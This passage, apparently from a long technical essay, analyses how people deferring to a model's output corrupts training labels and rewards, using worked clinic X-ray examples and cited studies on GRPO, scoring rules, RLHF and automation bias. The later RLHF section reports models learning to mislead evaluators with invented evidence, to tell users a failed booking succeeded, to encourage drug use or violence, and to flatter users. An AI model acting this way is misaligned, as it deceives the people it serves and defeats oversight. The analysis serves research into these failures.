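If k of the G answers earn 1, then σ = √(k(G − k))/G. Bay and Yearick prove that σ also determines the size of the update, which moves the model towards the answers that earned 1 and away from those that earned 0. The update is largest when the group splits evenly and zero when it is unanimous. In a unanimous group the formula would divide zero by zero, so programs set the advantages to zero by convention. *ExTra* (2026) confirms with a short proof that only a separate penalty for moving away from a reference model, if the developer uses one, can then change the model.

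In the clinic, suppose eight readers each see the same X-ray with a mark sampled from the model, which is positive half the time. If p is the average reward, all eight rewards are equal with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. This probability is 0.8% when deference d is 0, 66% at d = 0.9, 96% at d = 0.99 and 100% at d = 1.

Unanimous groups are common even when nobody defers. Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous on Big-Math, a collection of about 215,000 maths problems. This is often useful, and *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes it as a natural curriculum, because training concentrates on problems that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. But when readers defer, a group may be unanimous only because nobody checked the answers, and all eight can be wrong without affecting training.

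DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, discards unanimous groups and samples new ones. This works reasonably well under partial deference. In the coin-toss model, only an independent reader can overrule a mark, so every group that DAPO keeps contains at least one human judgement. Four out of five overruled marks on this X-ray are negative. However, the clinic would need about 24 readings to get one usable group at d = 0.9, and about 200 at d = 0.99.

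*EP-GRPO* (2026) lists other remedies. GRESO predicts which questions will produce unanimous groups and skips them, while RL-ZVP computes advantages from the model's uncertainty about each token, or piece of a word. None of these methods adds human information. At d = 1, DAPO would keep no groups, GRESO should skip every question, and RL-ZVP would train the model on its own uncertainty.

### Tiny differences become large ones

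A group whose rewards are all exactly equal at least does no harm. Now suppose the model also writes a short report on each X-ray, and the developer adds a bonus of up to 0.001 for brevity. All eight readers defer, so the rewards differ only in the bonus, and GRPO divides these small differences by an equally small standard deviation. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that if one reward in a group of eight is slightly higher than the other seven, that answer gets an advantage of 2.47 and the rest get −0.35, however small the difference. Many programs add a small constant to the standard deviation, but this limits the effect only when the differences are even smaller than these. A group with one correct answer and seven wrong ones would get the same advantages, so training would push the clinic's model toward shorter reports as strongly as toward a correct diagnosis.

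*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) examines a similar problem in AI agents on long tasks where most attempts fail. The agents received small extra rewards on top of the reward for success, and when every attempt in a group failed, these extra rewards supplied all of the differences between attempts. The effect on training was catastrophic with the division by σ and benign without it. A group in which every reader defers is the reverse case, where every attempt succeeds.

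If the small differences are random, GRPO magnifies noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the resulting error in the update grows at least in inverse proportion to the variance of the rewards. When that variance comes only from the gap between two marks, it is proportional to (1 − d)², so the error grows at least as fast as the figures in the last column of the table.

Developers can avoid magnifying trivial differences. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that leaving out the division improved both the quality and the variety of a model's answers when the scores came from a noisy reward model. The change made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free. Developers can also divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which gives nearly unanimous groups very little weight. Neither method restores the human signal that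 deference weakened.

Test scores don't always expose training on noise. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies training in which a coin flip decides whether each answer earns the reward, so the average advantage is zero. GRPO also *clips* its updates, limiting how far one step can change a probability. The paper shows that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal here either, though it does make the model concentrate on fewer answers. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the same narrowing with random rewards across a broad set of model families.

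Chen and colleagues nevertheless found that scores on a maths benchmark rose in some experiments, with models from several families. They conclude that neither clipping nor the narrowing explains the gains, while other researchers have found no consistent gain from random rewards. The dispute is unresolved, but a rising score is weak evidence that the rewards contain human judgement.

### What changes when the labels are stored

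At d = 1, all marks earn the same agreement reward because the reader copies whichever mark is being rewarded. The rewards differ if the developer stores the readings and later uses them as an answer key. Suppose the old model marked our X-ray negative, and a new model earns 1 for matching the stored reading. "Negative" now earns d + 0.2(1 − d) on average, and "positive" earns 0.8(1 − d). Once d exceeds 0.375, "negative" earns more, even though most readers would reject it on their own. At d = 1, "negative" earns 1 and "positive" earns 0.

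In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how much harm such a key can do. They trained a language model with GRPO on 800 maths problems after corrupting between 10% and 90% of the answers. In some runs, the false answers were strings the model would almost never produce, so all its attempts at those problems earned 0 and the problems had no effect on training. In others, the false answers were mistakes the model had just made.

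With half of the answer key corrupted, the average score on six maths benchmarks was nearly the same, 36.1 with the impossible answers and 35.5 with the model's own mistakes. With 90% corrupted, the scores were 36.2 and 21.7. The model had scored 24.8 before training, so training on a key that was mostly its own mistakes made it worse. Wrong labels that come from deference are of this harmful kind, because they are always answers that some version of the model gave.

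Yang and colleagues also tried replacing suspect labels with the model's most frequent answer, provided the model gave that answer consistently and increasingly often. This raised maths scores by an average of 3.9 points when the false labels were the model's own mistakes. It works because the model learns from the correctly labelled problems and gets better at the others. With 90% of the labels corrupted, the score reached only 25.1. If readers deferred on every case, the labels would already be the model's answers, and the method would only replace them with more of its answers.

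Supervised training has no reward, and the effect of full deference depends on what the clinic stores. Suppose the model gives our X-ray a 0.6 probability of being positive. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the log-odds is the predicted probability minus the label.

If the reader accepts the probability itself and the clinic stores 0.6, the gradient is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, and the model doesn't change. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) uses the term *soft pseudo-label* for a label like this, made up of a model's full set of probabilities.

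Most clinics would store a plain "positive", the model's top choice. The label is then 1 and the gradient is −0.4, so training raises the probability. With steps of size 1 on the log-odds, it rises from 0.6 to 0.69, 0.75 and 0.80, and continues towards 1. The survey *Self-Training* (2022) notes that labelling every example this way produces a classifier that performs identically to the original. Accuracy stays the same because the more likely answer on each film doesn't change. But the model becomes more confident, including where it is wrong, and *Segmentation with mixed supervision* (2021) warns that this can make early errors unrecoverable. A clinic that sends every film scored between 0.4 and 0.7 to a second reader would stop sending the film that started at 0.6 after two steps.

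The outcome differs again if the software samples its mark, showing "positive" on 60% of such films. The average gradient is then zero, which leaves only the random drift described earlier for d = 1. *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (2025) proves that the expected share never changes under this kind of copying, but that each run ends with all the probability on one outcome. In our X-ray example, 60% of runs would therefore end with a model that marks every such film positive, and 40% with one that marks every such film negative. Reaching that point takes an average of about 1,350 rounds with 1,000 films per round, but only 27 rounds with 20 films, according to a standard approximation from population genetics.

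Real networks do not copy exactly. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) compares them with the Wright–Fisher model, in which each generation of a population is a random sample of the last. Two networks that generated sequences lost variety more slowly than Wright–Fisher predicts because they also gave some probability to sequences they had never seen, but this also let spurious sequences survive. An agreement reward at d = 1 causes the same kind of drift if the developer does not subtract a baseline, since each sampled mark earns 1 and becomes a little more likely.

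### If the model is better than the reader

Some models are more accurate than the people who check them. Suppose the clinic's model is right on 95% of films and its readers on 85%. A reader who always defers gives 5% of patients a wrong diagnosis instead of 15%. If those are the only two choices, deferring is the right way to decide the case, and it seems odd to want the less accurate judgement in the training data.

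The objection has some force for training as well, because retraining on independent labels also copies the mistakes that most readers share.

But readers who are less accurate than the model overall can still correct it. Suppose the patient in our example does have the disease. Each independent reader has only an 80% chance of being right, yet "positive" earns the higher reward at every d below 1, and a model trained on that reward long enough will always be right about this film. Averaging over many readers removes random errors but not the errors that most readers share. Whether readers can correct the model therefore depends on whether most of them are right about the films it gets wrong, and comparing 95% with 85% doesn't settle that. Where they are right, full deference loses useful corrections, as it did with the 100 disputed X-rays.

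*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) provides some evidence that corrections get lost in this way. Raters who saw a model's judgement with its evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided raters on examples where the model was wrong. The analysis covered only examples on which the model had low confidence, which are the ones a sensible system would send to people.

Deference also hides any later decline. The hospital might buy a new scanner that lowers the model's accuracy from 95% to 80%. If the model and the readers make errors independently, blind labels would agree with the model on 81.5% of films before the change and 71% after it. About 130 blind readings from each period would reveal the drop at two standard errors, even though the readers were less accurate than the model at the start. With assisted labels at d = 0.9, agreement would fall only from 98.2% to 97.1%, and detecting the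 drop would take about 1,700 readings from each period. At d = 1, agreement would be 100% in both periods.

The claim that a model is better also needs evidence. In medicine, a biopsy or the later course of the disease may provide it, but many judgements have no such test. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, from Paul Christiano's writing on how to control AI, accepts that a machine may do better than a person who has to decide quickly or under emotional pressure. It proposes recording the circumstances of a decision and checking whether the machine or the person better predicts what people would conclude after long deliberation. If the machine does, the case against automating the decision becomes much weaker. The check works only if the people deliberating have not simply adopted the machine's answer.

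Passing it once is not enough, because the cases change and old training data become less relevant. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* therefore recommends that people keep labelling a small random share of cases as long as the system is in use.

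## What is rewarded when people defer on some decisions and not others?

When readers defer equally often to every prediction, the better prediction still receives slightly more reward. Under *selective deference*, how often readers defer depends on which prediction they see or how the model presents it, so a wrong prediction can receive more reward than the right one.

### A wrong mark that earns more

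Let d(a) be the deference rate when the model shows mark *a*. The expected agreement reward is then

R(a) = d(a) + (1 − d(a))·P(h = a).

Suppose a patient has the disease, and 80% of readers would call the X-ray positive without help. A positive mark means ordering more tests, so most readers look for themselves and only 20% defer. A negative mark lets them move on to the next film, and 90% defer. The rewards are

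positive (right): 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84

negative (wrong): 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92.

With enough training on this reward, the model would mark the film negative every time. If it always marked the film positive, agreement would be 84% and 84% of the stored readings would be correct. Always marking it negative would raise agreement to 92% but lower the share of correct readings to 8%.

More readings would not help. With uniform deference, extra data eventually reveal the right order, but here about 130 readings of each mark are enough to establish, at two standard errors, that the wrong mark earns more reward.

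A mark loses its reward only when a reader checks it and disagrees, so

1 − R(a) = (1 − d(a))·(1 − P(h = a)).

Readers who check would overrule the negative mark four times as often as the positive one (80% against 20%). The negative mark therefore earns more reward if readers check it less than a quarter as often as the positive one, and here they check it an eighth as often. If 95% of readers could see the disease unaided, that threshold would fall from a quarter to a nineteenth. Selective deference is therefore most dangerous on difficult films, where readers' own opinions are divided.

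The problem is not visible in the average deference rate. If the rate were uniformly 0.55, the average of 0.2 and 0.9, the reward would be 0.91 for the right mark and 0.64 for the wrong one.

Ordinary retraining on the stored readings has a milder version of the same fault. Suppose the model marks a share *m* of such films positive, and readers defer to positive marks at rate d₊ and to negative marks at rate d₋. Setting the share of positive stored readings equal to m gives the fixed point:

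m/(1 − m) = [h/(1 − h)] × [(1 − d₋)/(1 − d₊)].

With h = 0.8, this is 4 × 0.1/0.8 = 0.5, so the model settles at m = 1/3 whatever its starting point, even though readers working alone would call 80% of these films positive. If deference is uniform, the second bracket equals 1 and the model settles at h, as before.

### Winning deference with wording

A model that writes its own reports also controls their wording. Suppose readers defer to 20% of cautiously worded reports and 90% of confidently worded ones, whichever mark the report supports.

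| | Cautious wording (d = 0.2) | Confident wording (d = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Right mark | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Wrong mark | 0.36 | 0.92 |

A correct mark in confident wording gets the highest reward, so confidence alone doesn't necessarily make the model wrong. But it reduces the reward for being correct: a correct mark gets only 0.06 more than a wrong one once the model always sounds confident, compared with 0.48 more when it is cautious.

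The wrong mark earns more reward if correct reports tend to be more cautious. For instance, the correct report may need caveats that the incorrect one does not, or the developer may have trained the model to admit doubt on difficult films. The comparison is then between 0.84 and 0.92 again, and training removes the right answer along with the caveats.

People rely on confident wording. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) estimates the risk of relying on a wrong answer by multiplying the rate at which a model is overconfident by the rate at which people rely on confidently worded answers. Averaged across languages, this risk was nearly 10% for GPT-4o, and 40% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, raters also over-relied on help that included the AI's verdict and confidence score, but not on search results and quoted evidence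 alone.

Developers usually limit how strongly training optimises for reward by penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this kind of training, which in the ideal case multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βR) and rescales the results to sum to 1, where R is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the optimisation. The wrong mark's lead of 0.08 in reward therefore multiplies its odds by e^(0.08β). A model that started at even odds would give the wrong mark 69% of the time at β = 10 and 98% of the time at β = 50.

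They prove that training makes a trait more common exactly when, among the original model's answers to a prompt, the trait is positively correlated with e^(βR). The trait could be a confident tone, greater length or agreement with the user, and it can spread without anyone wanting it or noticing it. If the original model always or never shows the trait on a prompt, this kind of training cannot make it more common there.

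### Predictions that change what they predict

When people defer to a confident report, the recorded label matches the report whether or not the report is correct. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study the incentives that arise whenever a report can influence the outcome it predicts. An expert, either a person or an AI system, reports probabilities and earns a score once the outcome is known. A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if the expert's true belief is the only report with the highest expected score. The usual proofs that a rule is strictly proper assume that the report can't influence the outcome.

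Let f(p) be the probability that the expert assigns to an outcome after reporting p. The report is honest if f(p) = p, that is, if p is a fixed point of f, and f may have several. In the paper's example, a newspaper's AI forecasts a run on a bank, and readers see the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money. With the response curve the paper chose, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate. The quadratic score, a standard proper rule, gives the 10% and 90% forecasts the same expected score, although the 90% forecast probably ruins the bank.

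Even when there is only one fixed point, it may not be the report that scores best. The clinic example showed this for deference rates above one half, and it also happens at lower rates if h is not exactly one half. Suppose the clinic's software shows a probability p that a film is positive. Readers adopt it on 30% of films, recording "positive" with probability p, and judge the rest independently, with h = 0.6. Then f(p) = 0.42 + 0.3p, and the only honest report is 0.6, which has an expected squared error of 0.240. A report of 0.675 has a slightly lower error, 0.238, even though only about 62% of the labels are then positive.

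Near the fixed point, a small change in the report barely reduces accuracy, because an honest report already fits the labels as well as possible. But the change also moves the labels, and moving them away from an even split makes them easier to predict.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper scoring rule avoids the problem in general. For any such rule and any fixed point short of certainty, some response curve has that point as its only fixed point but gives a better score to another report. If the response curve is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth curves, the best report is almost never a fixed point, unless it is at the edge of the range.

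For two outcomes there is a repair. Let g(p) be how much more the expert earns if the film turns out positive than if it turns out negative, after reporting p. This is the expert's incentive to push the labels towards "positive". The slope g′(p) measures how sharply the rule punishes a misreport. At the best report, unless it is 0 or 1, these two forces balance:

p − f(p) = d·g(p)/g′(p).

With the squared error, g(p) = 2p − 1 and g′(p) = 2, so the report of 0.675 is off by 0.3 × 0.175, or about 0.05. With an exponential rule, g(p) = e^(Kp), the ratio g/g′ is 1/K for every p, so the report is off by d/K, which is 0.01 when K = 30.

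The exponential rule, however, penalizes errors very unevenly. At K = 30, the penalty for a small misreport is about 150 times as large when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half. A model trained with this rule might therefore predict badly near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule offering such a guarantee has this defect, and that the defect worsens exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

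No proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small when there are three or more outcomes, as when the software must choose between several diagnoses. With two outcomes, the possible reports lie on a line, and the rule only has to steepen along that line. With three, the reports fill a triangle, and a rule that steepens fast enough in one direction can't also curve enough across that direction. In simulations with five outcomes and 948 random linear responses, the best report under the quadratic score missed the resulting probabilities by an average distance of 0.10.

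Changing the training procedure works better than changing the score. Ordinary retraining fits the model to labels collected while the previous model was in use, so it can settle at a fixed point, whereas reinforcement learning on an agreement reward rewards the model for shifting the labels. But a fixed point only ensures that the model's predictions match what readers will record. In the example of selective deference, the model that marked one third of the films positive was at a fixed point but was a poor guide to who had the disease.

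### Accurate predictions that do harm

When doctors act on a forecast, they can change the patient's outcome as well as the record. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give fewer end-stage cancer patients radiotherapy because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, then treats only the patients with the better outlook. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worse outlook, but their tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients whom radiotherapy would have helped.

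For example, suppose half the patients have fast-growing tumours. Of these, 40% live six months with radiotherapy and 20% without it. In the other half, 70% live six months either way. When everyone received treatment, the model's AUC was 0.65. After deployment it rises to 0.75, because the patients the model predicted would die now die more often. The records and the ranking of patients are accurate, but the policy has halved survival among those with fast-growing tumours.

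Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a rising AUC can mean either harm or benefit, even in a simple setting with two groups of patients and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. If the hospital now treats only patients with a good outlook, a rising AUC means harm if it used to treat everyone and benefit if it used to treat no one. If it now treats only high-risk patients, the reverse is true. A monitoring team therefore can't interpret the AUC without knowing how doctors treated patients before.

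They also prove that a model whose probabilities are correct both before and after deployment has not changed anyone's outcome, so it is useless for choosing treatments. The result does not apply to the X-ray clinic, because the model there affects only the labels.

Predictions can also become more accurate without any change in the predictor. In Naito and Shirado (2026), *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, participants could take one box or two. Box A held $1. Box B held $3 if an "AI" had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted both. No AI made a real prediction. In the last of the paper's four studies, 201 people played five rounds, and the supposed AI always predicted "both" for some participants and always "only B" for the others. Its overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%.

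The increase came from people who always faced the prediction "both". By the last round, only 30.6% of them still took Box B alone, while behaviour in the other group stayed about the same. Naito and Shirado compare this to a self-fulfilling prophecy. A simpler explanation is also possible: anyone in the first group who took Box B alone received nothing, so they had good reason to switch. In either case, participants were adapting to the consequences of the predictions. This was not deference as defined here, because they saw each prediction only after choosing. But a developer who looked only at the accuracy figures might conclude that the predictor had improved.

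### Training language models on approval

In RLHF, the reward comes from a person's approval, or from a model of that approval, and a rater can approve a wrong answer without deferring. The rater may independently hold the same mistaken belief, in which case P(h = a) is already high for the wrong answer. The rater may also check the answer and miss the error because of how the model wrote it. The coin toss leaves out this last case because it assumes that anyone who checks decides as if the model had said nothing.

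Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested the effect on real evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. The question-answering model learned from one of two reward models, and the programming model was rewarded when its programs passed the two simplest tests for each problem. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, and were paid more for correct verdicts.

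Training raised approval by 6.0 and 9.4 points in the two question-answering experiments and by 14.3 points in programming, while correctness barely improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points in the experiment where approval rose by 9.4. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators in that experiment approved 47% of the answers before training and 70% after. In the programming experiment, the same figure rose from 30% to 48%.

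Evaluators here erred mainly because their checks failed, rather than because they deferred. They don't seem to have checked the trained model's work less. They used the full three minutes on answers about the passages from both versions of the model, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. But its wrong programs were harder to read and could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, and its wrong answers about the passages included more convincing invented evidence.

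It is less clear that normal RLHF would produce this result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original paper's code and found that the training program cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model was not given the passages, so its rewards could depend on how plausible an argument sounded but not on whether it was true. The model being trained could therefore learn little besides persuasion.

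Chandna and colleagues reran one of the question-answering experiments with a newer model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall. They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the programming experiment, where the cuts were less severe. Wen and colleagues told them that they had limited the information deliberately, because human raters can't read everything either. That is true of some rating jobs, but the size of the original effect is probably a poor guide to RLHF in which the reward model can see the evidence.

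Users may be easier to mislead than paid raters, because they often can't see what the model did. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. The users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see the tool, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. This comes close to selective deference, since the users accept the model's claim about the booking without checking it. When the researchers used another AI to filter out harmful conversations before training, the model stopped lying about the booking and instead learned to talk users out of the trip.

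Other behaviours in the study had different causes. In simulated therapy sessions, users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence gave higher ratings to a chatbot that encouraged them. These users were rewarding validation and had no prediction to defer to. Even when only 2% of users rated this way, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while behaving properly with almost everyone else.

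Even a small group of readers who defer selectively can matter. Suppose 2% of the clinic's readers do so, as in the first example, and the rest never defer. A model that can't tell readers apart earns 0.80 for the right mark and 0.21 for the wrong one, so it learns to show the right one. A model that can recognise the 2% earns more by showing them the wrong mark. This raises its average reward by only 0.0016, so the developer would be unlikely to notice.

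Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, which they designed to give exploitable feedback. Their results show what models can learn from such users, but not how common such users are. A later study, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), also found that satisfaction and misleading language can rise together. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating, while empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unsupported claims and misleading uses of true statements all became more common. A top rating doesn't show whether the evaluator checked anything, so deference is one of several possible explanations.

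With sycophancy, the influence runs from the person to the model, which tells users what they want to hear. Shapira and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user stated a false belief, then used publicly available reward models to score 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as their theory predicts. They conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person may hold the false belief. In that case h itself would be wrong, and a blind label from the same person wouldn't correct it.

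Approval may not be the main source of sycophancy, however. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage in three families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Preference training raised it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Most of it was already present after the models had learned from example answers. This is compatible with the results of Shapira and colleagues, whose reward models favoured correction on most prompts. But much of the example text came from larger models that had gone through preference training, so human approval could have shaped the smaller models' sycophancy before their own preference training began.

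## How far do people follow the model in practice?

The examples so far use invented deference rates. Experiments suggest that real rates are usually well below 1 but depend heavily on the task. Few experiments measure *d* directly, because that requires knowing what the same person would have decided alone.

### Labels with no single right answer

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Hope Schroeder, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara asked annotators to read 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and choose which of 20 themes, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism", applied. One group worked without help, and the others saw GPT-4's labels in one of three ways: as a line of "suggested tags", as the same line with a note that the tags came from AI, or as options already highlighted on the form. Five people labelled each excerpt in each condition. Including partial replications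 on conversations from Boston and with Meta's Llama model, 410 people took part.

Without help, a majority of the five annotators chose only 40% of the tags that GPT-4 had picked. When they could see those tags, a majority chose 81–87% of them, depending on the form. All five chose 8% of the tags without help and 28–38% with it, most often when the form highlighted the tags. Agreement between annotators, which researchers often take as a sign of quality, rose here because everyone had seen the same suggestions.

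The suggestions also raised GPT-4's measured performance. The F1 score combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels that it finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided majority labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones, although its own labels were identical in both cases. The suggestions also changed what the labels showed about the community. Unaided annotators found "basing decisions on data" as a motive for vaccination decisions in 4 excerpts, while those who saw the plain list of tags found it in 19.

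Majority votes exaggerate individual deference, because a modest shift in each person's choices can turn many minorities into majorities. But the published figures set limits on how often the average annotator chose a suggested tag. The average number of votes per tag equals the share of tags with at least one vote, plus the share with at least two, and so on up to five. When annotators worked without suggestions, 40% of GPT-4's tags got at least three votes, 24% got at least four and 8% got all five. The shares with at least one and at least two votes are missing, but each must lie between 40% and 100%, so the average annotator chose between 30% and 54% of the tags. The same calculation gives 65–78% for annotators who saw the suggestions. In the coin-toss model, *d* is therefore between 0.24 and 0.68. Both extremes require unusual voting patterns, so about a half is a reasonable guess.

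Some of that is probably not deference. With 20 themes to remember, people overlook some, and a suggestion may remind them of one that they then agree applies. The annotators also didn't seem to be rushing. They spent 66–79 seconds on an excerpt with GPT-4's tags and 54 seconds without, though the assisted form included an extra question, and they failed the built-in comprehension checks about equally often. The assisted labels were certainly closer to GPT-4's, but nobody can say whether they were worse, because the labels are a matter of interpretation.

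### Answers that people can check

Beck and colleagues used a task with a right answer. Their 2,784 participants looked at tables from company reports and judged whether a greenhouse-gas emissions figure, given "according to the AI", was correct. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves to control the errors. Each person saw ten tables. The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong, and four of the remaining seven were wrong.

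People caught some types of error much more often than others. They caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required applying the task's rules about which emissions count.

These rates help separate deference from failed checking. Anyone who defers accepts a wrong digit, and people accepted it in only 18% of answers, so *d* was at most 0.18 on those tables. If people deferred equally often on the harder tables, at least 62% of those who checked the figure against the rules still accepted the error. In that case, most of the bad labels there came from people who checked but did not know enough to catch the error. Urging annotators to pay more attention would probably help little.

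The experiment also varied how much work it took to disagree. Some participants only had to click "incorrect", while others also had to enter the right value. Those who had to enter it made fewer corrections, accepting more wrong suggestions but also rejecting fewer right ones. Their accuracy was no lower (68% against 66%), so a developer who tracked only accuracy would not notice that the extra step was discouraging corrections, which are needed to train the next model.

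Neither the quality of the first three suggestions nor a £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made a clear difference to how people handled the other seven suggestions. Attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had completed a survey of these attitudes, and those who viewed AI more favourably missed more errors. Sceptics were more accurate overall, even though they also rejected more correct suggestions. Participants who had not taken the survey behaved much like the more favourable half, so an ordinary crowd of annotators may tend to trust AI suggestions. The link between attitude and accuracy is a correlation, so choosing sceptical annotators might not improve accuracy in the same way.

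*Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022) also found that monetary incentives did not change how much people relied on the model. In this experiment, 493 crowdworkers predicted whether criminal defendants would be rearrested, then saw a model's forecast and could revise their answers. But people who learned the actual outcomes of their first 15 cases agreed with the model less on the next 15 (66% of the time instead of 76% in one comparison). The models were right on only 66% of test cases, so the feedback probably exposed their mistakes. Annotators in ordinary labelling jobs rarely get such feedback.

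### Automation bias and anchoring

Psychologists describe two mechanisms that could make people follow a model. *Automation bias* is the tendency to let a system's output replace one's own search for evidence. A radiologist with this bias may accept a false alarm without studying the film, or overlook a tumour because the model did not mark it. *Anchoring* is the tendency to give too much weight to the first answer one sees. An anchored radiologist studies the film, but starts from the model's answer and adjusts too little.

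Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, treat anchoring as one facet of automation bias, but the two can produce different labels. Suppose a pathologist would estimate that 10% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, and the AI's estimate is 40%. If the pathologist adopts the AI's figure on 44% of such images, the stored labels are a mixture of 40s and 10s. If the pathologist instead moves 44% of the way towards the AI's figure every time, every label is about 23, and none exactly matches the AI's prediction. The average label is the same in both cases, so under anchoring a model that learns the average follows the same recursion as before, with the weight on the AI's answer in place of *d*.

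Anchoring also has less effect on a yes-or-no decision when the case is clear. With a cut-off of 25%, the pathologist who moves from 10% to 23% still answers "below". One whose own estimate was 20% would move to 29% and answer "above". Uncritical adoption changes the answer in both cases.

The mechanisms should also lead people to follow the model under different conditions. Automation bias should grow when checking takes effort or when the system has been reliable, because both make checking seem less worthwhile. Participants made fewer corrections when they had to type a value, which fits this. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera with a finding that also fits, that people made more errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Anchoring should persist even when people check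 carefully, and should be strongest when they are unsure. Asking people for an answer before showing them the prediction should weaken both effects.

Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 pathology experts, over half of whom had more than 15 years' experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on screen. A ten-second countdown ran for half of the images in each round. The AI's estimates were highly accurate for about half of the images and substantially wrong for the rest.

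In the experts' assisted estimates, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.44 and their own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55. This suggests anchoring, though 0.44 probably overstates the AI's influence. A second unaided estimate would also have tended towards the AI's figure, because both track the true percentage, but nobody repeated the task without the AI to measure this effect.

The researchers counted reversals by checking whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold for one type of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 assisted readings, the expert moved to the AI's side. This corrected a mistake in 29 readings and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38, or about 7% of all assisted readings. Earlier medical studies found rates of 6–11%. The rate among readings with wrong advice must have been higher than 7%, because the 560 include readings where the AI was right.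 But some experts would have changed sides on a second look even without the AI.

Time pressure raised the weight experts gave the AI's figure from 0.41 to 0.48, but there were 19 harmful reversals both with and without time pressure. The wrong answers were off by an average of 28 percentage points under time pressure and 19 without it. With only 19 reversals in each group, the standard error of that difference is about 6 points, so it could easily be chance. Across all images, the AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 points without time pressure and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

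### Does independent judgement change with exposure?

Using a model for a long time could change how often people defer to it and what they would decide without it. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) call the first change the *habituation effect* and the second the *skilling effect*. The habituation effect is the difference between people who have had the tool all along and people using it for the first time. The skilling effect is the difference between people who have just lost the tool and people who never had it. To measure both, they propose randomly assigning some people to start and stop using the tool at different times, and others to always or never have it. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed, only 51 dealt with behaviour that changes over time.

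*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) followed one full cycle of the feedback loop. Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second per set and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sad, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time. The network exaggerated the bias because the labels were noisy. When the researchers trained it on accurate labels with the same slight bias towards "sad", the bias stayed at 3 percentage points, but when they trained it on random labels with that bias, it answered "sad" every time.

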